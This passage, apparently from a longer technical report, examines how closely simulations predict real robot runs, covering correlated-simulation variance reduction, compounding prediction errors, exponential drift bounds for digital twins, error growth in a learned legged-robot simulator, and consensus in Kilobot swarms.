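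Averaging many simulations from each starting situation removes the simulator's own random variation. This raises the correlation to √s, or 0.45 here, and makes the 100 real runs as informative as 125. More simulation can't improve on this, because the real robots' choices remain unpredictable, as drivers' choices do for traffic simulators.

*Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (Hemo, Sefi and colleagues, 2026) proves a corresponding result for training controllers. The variance in what a controller learns from real data comes from which situations happen to be in the data and from what happens at random in each. If the simulator draws its outcomes independently, it can reduce only the variance that comes from the choice of situations.

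They tested the method between two simulators, one of which stood in for reality. For a simulated humanoid, the correction always gave better estimates than "real" data alone. Mixing in simulated data without correcting it worked better than the correction when there were fewer than about 2,000 "real" samples, but with more samples, its bias kept the error from falling as far. The method has to reset the simulator to each real state, so it doesn't directly apply when part of that state is hidden.

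To raise the correlation for their robot arm, Badithela and colleagues gave the real and simulated controllers the same random seed, so that both drew the same numbers, and averaged 20 simulations from slightly different positions around each real start. Matching seeds is less useful for a swarm. If a real robot detects a wall one step later than its simulated copy, it may use its next random number for a different decision, and the two then stop making the same choices.

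The correlation for the car was probably high largely because the simulator rebuilt each scene from a recording of a real drive, including what the surrounding traffic had done. The cloakroom robots had no such link between real and simulated runs. In the low-fidelity simulator, each robot picked a new random heading every 0.4 seconds, or about 500 times per run. Its starting position is probably a poor predictor of whether it later enters the red zone, so pairing the runs would have helped little.

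### Rules that robots rarely break

Statistical correction helps least with the rarest violations. Estimating a probability θ to within 10% of its value, with 95% confidence, takes about 400/θ runs, as *Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations* (2026) calculates for power cuts. For a rule that robots break once in 1,000 runs, that would be 400,000 real runs. A correlation of 0.8 would reduce this to 144,000, which would take 333 days of continuous testing at 200 seconds per run. With only 100 real runs, there is a 90% chance of seeing no violations, in which case there would be no data for choosing β.

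*Sim2Val* also notes that the method estimates an average and may miss problems in rare, dangerous conditions. The method assumes that the tests represent normal use, but real test programmes often favour difficult situations.

For road traffic, engineers can use existing crash statistics. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) gives simulated drivers a probability of making each kind of error, such as running a red light. It then repeatedly adjusts these probabilities until the simulated mix of crash types matches the real one, assuming that doubling the rate of an error doubles the crashes it causes. This calibrates the crashes that human errors cause, but it doesn't test how the simulated drivers react to a new self-driving car.

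## How the errors compound and what stops them

Engineers can use a simulated run to correct a real one only while the two runs stay similar. Motor bias, random choices and hidden state can each make the runs diverge, and each makes errors from the other two more likely.

### Three encounters between two robots

Suppose that two delivery robots cross paths repeatedly. At each encounter, one of them gives way by turning left or right at random. Where it goes next depends on its load, which the simulator can't observe. The simulator is right about whether the robots meet with probability 0.9, about the turn with probability 0.5 and about the load with probability 0.95. If these are independent, it gets everything about one encounter right with probability

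0.9 × 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.4275

The probability that the full history still matches after three encounters is 0.4275³, or 0.078.

| What an engineer corrects | Match after 1 encounter | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.428 | 0.078 | 0.0002 |
| Only the load | 0.450 | 0.091 | 0.0003 |
| Only the encounter | 0.475 | 0.107 | 0.0006 |
| Encounter and load | 0.500 | 0.125 | 0.001 |
| Only the turn | 0.855 | 0.625 | 0.21 |

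Correcting both the encounter and the load gives a perfect model of the two robots, but the simulator still reproduces three encounters only one time in eight because it draws its own random turns. To do better, the simulator needs the random numbers the real robot will draw, or it must be restarted after someone observes which way the robot turned.

An engineer who only needs the range of possible outcomes has different priorities. If the simulated agents turn left half the time, the turns are already accurate enough for that purpose, so the remaining errors are in the encounters and the loads.

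### What one missed encounter does to a shared seed

If the simulator uses the robot's program and random seed, it draws the same sequence of numbers and can predict every turn. This seems to raise the probability of matching three encounters to 0.625.

But one error can cause another. Suppose motor bias takes the real robot slightly off course, so that it misses the second encounter. The simulated robot meets its neighbour there and uses its second random number, while the real robot keeps its second number for the next encounter. From then on, the simulated robot is one number ahead, and its turns match the real robot's only by chance.

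The shared seed therefore helps at encounter k only if the simulator was right about all k − 1 encounters before it. If the robots do meet at encounter k, the turn matches with probability

0.9^(k−1) + ½ (1 − 0.9^(k−1))

This probability is 1 at the first encounter, 0.91 at the third, 0.69 at the tenth and 0.57 at the twentieth, when the seed predicts little better than a coin toss. The 0.625 for a fully matching history still holds, because a history with a missed encounter already counts as a mismatch. But the simulator can't predict anything after the miss. A programmer could keep the sequences aligned by making both robots draw a number every second, whether they need it or not, but the robots would still have to turn within the same second.

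A wrong turn can also make the robot's hidden state wrong. The robot may enter a different aisle and collect a different load, which changes its destination and its next encounter.

Dependence between errors can also help. If the load stays the same for the whole run, the simulator has to guess it only once instead of three times, and the probability of a full match rises from 0.078 to 0.9³ × 0.5³ × 0.95, or 0.087. But a wrong guess then affects every encounter.

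In a larger fleet, a robot that is off course can disturb every robot it meets. If each robot meets another every 30 seconds, and a disturbed robot always disturbs the one it meets, the number of disturbed robots can double every 30 seconds, growing from one to 64 in three minutes.

In *The Holy Grail of Multi-Robot Planning* (2021), Prorok, Blumenkamp and colleagues named such interactions as one reason controllers transfer less well from simulation to groups of robots than to single robots. For example, a drone's turbulence pushes other drones nearby. They also pointed out that simulated robots usually exchange messages in step during training, while real messages arrive at irregular times or not at all. They knew of no study that had measured how this affects controllers. The eight drones in the 2026 collision tests received only about 60% of their messages in the field.

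### How fast a small drift can grow

Until the first missed encounter, the real and simulated robots simply drift apart. Let d be the distance between them. The model's own error adds at most ε to this distance every second. The distance also feeds on itself, because a robot in a slightly different place gets different sensor readings and steers differently. If each millimetre of separation adds at most L millimetres per second, then

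d′ ≤ ε + L d

where d′ is the rate at which the distance grows. Moving L d to the left and multiplying both sides by e^(−Lt) turns the left side into the derivative of a product:

(d e^(−Lt))′ ≤ ε e^(−Lt)

If the robots start together, adding this up from time 0 to t gives

d e^(−Lt) ≤ (ε/L)(1 − e^(−Lt))

and multiplying by e^(Lt) gives the bound

d(t) ≤ (ε/L)(e^(Lt) − 1)

With a model error of 5 mm/s and a sensitivity of 0.1 per second, the accumulated error is at most 86 mm after 10 seconds and 954 mm after 30 seconds. If the sensitivity were zero, these bounds would be 50 mm and 150 mm.

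A better model of the motors extends the prediction horizon less than proportionally. Halving ε increases the time the bound takes to reach 954 mm from 30 seconds to 37, and dividing ε by ten increases it to 53. Halving L increases it to 47 seconds, so making the robots less sensitive to small differences can be more effective than modeling their motors more accurately.

The bound only works for smooth motion. When a robot has to pass an obstacle on the left or the right, a one-millimetre difference in position can change which side it takes, and no finite L describes that. Suppose the delivery robots are certain to meet as long as the real one is within 10 cm of its predicted position. The bound guarantees that it stays that close for the first 11 seconds. After that, the robots may not meet, and the error can jump.

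### Thirty seconds without contact

Hossain, Dey and colleagues (2024), in *SERN*, proved a bound of the same form for a wheeled robot and its digital twin. Their system normally corrects the twin from the robot's reports. If contact is lost, the twin keeps moving according to the last commands it received. After T seconds without contact, the error e satisfies

e(T) ≤ e(0) e^(L_x T) + (L_u/L_x)(e^(L_x T) − 1) δ

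L_x is the sensitivity to position and speed, L_u is the sensitivity to commands, and δ is the largest difference between the commands that the robot and the twin follow. L_u δ replaces ε. The extra term accounts for any error that already existed when contact was lost, which also grows.

The proof assumes that the robot and the twin follow the same equations of motion, so new errors can come only from different commands. It does not cover a slipping wheel or a motor that pulls left, unless one treats the effect as a difference in commands.

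In the test, Hossain's team cut the connection for 30 seconds while the robot was moving. When contact returned, the twin was about 5 cm from the robot, while a version that did not predict the robot's motion was more than 20 cm off. The example above gives a bound of 95 cm for the same length of time, which is consistent with the measured error because a bound describes the worst case. The test doesn't confirm the bound, however, because the paper gives no values for L_x, L_u or δ, and almost any result would fit a bound with unspecified constants.

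If the twin and the robot started together, a 5 cm error after 30 seconds means that their average velocities differed by less than 2 mm/s. That is very accurate for a robot driving at normal speed, but the paper reports neither the robot's speed nor the number of blackouts. If the twin without prediction stayed where it was, its error of "more than 20 cm" is how far the robot had moved, and the test may have been easy.

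The last commands are also a good guide only while the robot has no reason to change them. If a robot travelling at 0.5 m/s turned 90 degrees halfway through the blackout, it would end up more than 10 metres from its twin.

### Growth rates in a learned simulator

In November 2026, *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* measured how much a simulator amplifies its own errors. The simulator is a neural network that predicts a walking robot's next state 50 times per simulated second and uses each prediction as the input for the next.

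The audit measured the growth rate by running two copies of the network from almost identical internal states, giving them the same commands, and averaging the rate at which the gap between them widened. This rate plays a similar role to L, but it is a measured average instead of a worst case, and it can be negative. It depended strongly on how many steps in a row the network had to predict from its own output during training.

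| Steps predicted in a row during training | Growth rate per second | A gap of 1 becomes, after 2 s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.61 | 3.4 |
| 2 | +0.44 | 2.4 |
| 8 | −0.43 | 0.42 |
| 16 | −1.13 | 0.10 |
| 32 | −1.38 | 0.06 |

A network that always receives the true previous state in training never has to recover from its own mistakes. A short test can make this kind of training look better than it is. In a related comparison in the audit, networks trained this way had 10% less error one step ahead than networks trained on their own eight-step predictions, but twice as much after two seconds and five times as much after 7.4 seconds.

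The audit also compared each network with a forecast that the robot stays in its starting state. The networks trained on true states became less accurate than this forecast after 29 steps, or about 0.6 seconds.

The no-change forecast of position is easy to beat because the robot walked about 1.5 metres in the two seconds. Networks trained on true states misplaced it by 0.84 metres, and those trained on their own predictions by 0.51 metres. Assuming that the robot kept its last measured velocity gave a smaller error, 0.45 metres, so a comparison with constant velocity would be a better test for moving robots.

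A negative growth rate doesn't mean that the predictions are accurate. In the audit's main group of 97 simulators, 17 were worse than the no-change forecast after two seconds, and 15 of these had a growth rate of zero or less. Two copies of a simulator can converge on the same wrong answer. If gaps shrink at a rate c, the inequality for drift becomes

d′ ≤ ε − c d, which gives d(t) ≤ (ε/c)(1 − e^(−ct))

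The bound levels off at ε/c, so it is large when the model error ε is large. For example, removing 30% of a network's weights barely changed the growth rate, but after 57 steps the network was worse than the no-change forecast.

The original network, by contrast, had low errors despite a growth rate of +0.70. It was trained on about 750 times as much data, possibly including the test recordings. If ε is small enough, even an error that doubles every second stays small for several seconds. All these recordings came from a simulated robot with one gait on flat ground, so the growth rates may not apply to real robots or fleets.

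### Feedback and fresh measurements

Feedback can make real robots behave like the simulators with negative growth rates. If the real and simulated robots both steer towards the same line, the distance between them shrinks even though the model of the motors is wrong. With a model error of 5 mm/s, the bounds are:

| Time | Differences persist | Differences grow, L = 0.1 per second | Differences shrink, c = 0.1 per second |
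|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 5 mm | 5.3 mm | 4.8 mm |
| 10 s | 50 mm | 86 mm | 32 mm |
| 30 s | 150 mm | 954 mm | 48 mm |
| 60 s | 300 mm | 20 m | 50 mm |

The three cases are almost identical in the first second, so an engineer can't tell from a short test whether an error will stay at 5 cm or reach 20 metres.

Restarting the simulation from new measurements also limits the error. Even in the case where the error grows, restarting every ten seconds keeps it below 86 mm if the measurements are exact. A measurement error of 10 mm would add as much as 27 mm to that error by the end of each interval. However, the e-puck experiment showed that frequent restarts can hide a slow fault.

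In the delivery robot example, with a restart after each encounter, the simulator has a 0.4275 chance of getting each one right, for an average of 1.3 out of three. A camera can't show a robot's load, but it can show which way the robot goes next, which may reveal the load.

Hossain's team tested the value of corrections on a robot that had to cross a wooden bridge. They placed fallen logs on the bridge in the virtual world, although the real bridge was clear. A robot that followed only the virtual world reached its goal in 14 of 20 trials, one that used only its own sensors in 17, and one that used both but trusted its sensors when they disagreed in 19. The virtual world clearly needed correcting, but it is less certain that it helped the robot, because using both led to only two more successes than using sensors alone. The paper gives a 95% interval of 81% to 89% for the 17 successes, but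 20 trials are too few for that precision, and a standard calculation gives about 62% to 97%.

Measurements use radio capacity, so newer systems request only selected ones. In *A Query-Driven Communication-Efficient Digital Twins Design for Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a digital twin of a road requests data about specific obstacles from specific cars, based on what it needs for planning. This reduced the error in planned positions by up to 24% compared with other methods, but only in simulation. Yang and colleagues warn that a twin that has drifted may request the wrong information and drift further. Their system therefore starts with coarse queries and refines them over several time steps.

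In the audit of the learned simulator, three warning signs failed to beat restarts on a fixed schedule: the mismatch between joint angles and speeds, the disagreement between five versions of the prediction, and the average of these two signals.

Physical laws can correct predictions too, but only if they hold exactly. The vector for the direction of gravity always has a length of one, and enforcing this in the simulator reduced its error after 7.4 seconds by 3.5%. Forcing the joint angles to follow the predicted joint speeds, a relation that is only approximate at 50 steps per second, multiplied the error by 2.3.

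### When a group settles on an answer

Differences can also shrink because a group has a stable state to return to. For example, six milling robots re-formed their circle after one of them broke it.

Colombo, Eyrea Irazú and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Role of Uninformed Participants in Collective Decision Making*, found a related pattern in ten recorded runs of a Kilobot swarm that had to choose between two sites. They counted the robots signalling for each site, n_A and n_B, and calculated

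|D|, where D = (n_A − n_B) / (n_A + n_B)

|D| is 0 when the swarm is evenly split and 1 when every signalling robot prefers the same site. Its variance across runs grew until about iteration 305, then collapsed as all the swarms approached agreement. Half of the runs had passed |D| = 0.5 by about iteration 300.

A simple equation can produce both phases. Suppose that D changes at the rate k(D − D³). A small gap between two runs then grows at the rate

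k(1 − 3D²)

This is k when the swarm is evenly split and −2k when it agrees, so the swarm amplifies differences until |D| reaches 0.58 and then removes them. The equation is only an illustration, and nobody fitted it to the Kilobots.

The variance of |D| could collapse even if the outcome remained unpredictable. If five swarms had unanimously chosen site A and five site B, |D| would be 1 in all ten runs and its variance would be zero. The variance also has to fall as |D| approaches 1 in every run, because 1 is its maximum. A simulator might therefore correctly predict that a swarm will agree, and roughly when, but not which site it will choose.

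It is also unclear whether the ten runs were physical. Colombo and colleagues describe 100 Kilobots and two identical sites, and cite an experiment with that set-up, but their data come from a different paper. That paper, *Robust distributed decision-making in robot swarms* (2018), reports both simulations and experiments with 400 real Kilobots. According to a co-author's 2017 Robohub article of the same title, the sites had different qualities, 9 and 7. The 2026 analysis by Colombo and colleagues also gives time in iterations instead of minutes. The runs may therefore be simulated, so they are not firm evidence about physical robots. Colombo and colleagues call them "supportive rather than decisive" for their theory, in which undecided members delay a split in the group.

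The 2017 swarm of real robots is better evidence that a group can correct individual errors. A robot that heard the opposite opinion became undecided, and an undecided robot adopted the next opinion it heard. About 10% of the robots signalled at random, as if they were broken. All the working robots still agreed on the better site in just over four minutes, because a robot that picked up a wrong opinion soon met others that corrected it. Under a faster rule, in which robots copied a neighbour's opinion immediately, an average of fewer than 90% chose the better site.

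### The earlier cases compared

In the earlier experiments, error growth depended more on whether something returned the robots to the predicted course than on the length of the prediction. An e-puck near a wall was already hard to predict after ten seconds, while a robot with a camera could stay close to its line for as long as it drove. Most of the teams measured only the final error, so some entries in the last column are inferred from the robots' behaviour or from calculations.

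| Case | Main mismatch | Quantity predicted | Horizon | Error over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kilobot driving straight | Motor bias | Position of one robot | 1 minute | Grew, at first with the square of time |
| Robotarium robot with camera feedback | Motor bias | Shape of one path | One run | Levelled off at a few millimetres |
| E-puck near a wall | Infrared sensor model | Position of one robot | 5 to 15 s | Grew after each turn at the wall, until the next restart |
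| Robotarium robots chasing prey | Small position errors that changed the prey's reaction | Tags per run | One run | Grew until the runs had little in common |
| Guppies led by a robot | Response to the leader | Goals reached | 15 minutes | Unknown, only totals compared |
| Road traffic | Drivers' choices | Range of possible movements | 8 s | Unknown, one score for the whole period |
| Six TurboPis milling | Missed detections | Whether a circle forms | No fixed limit | Shrank when the circle formed again |
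| Seven TurboPis milling | Probably missed detections | Whether a circle lasts | No fixed limit | Grew until the circle broke apart |
| Cloakroom robots | Not identified | Time in front of the fire exit | 200 s | Probably grew |
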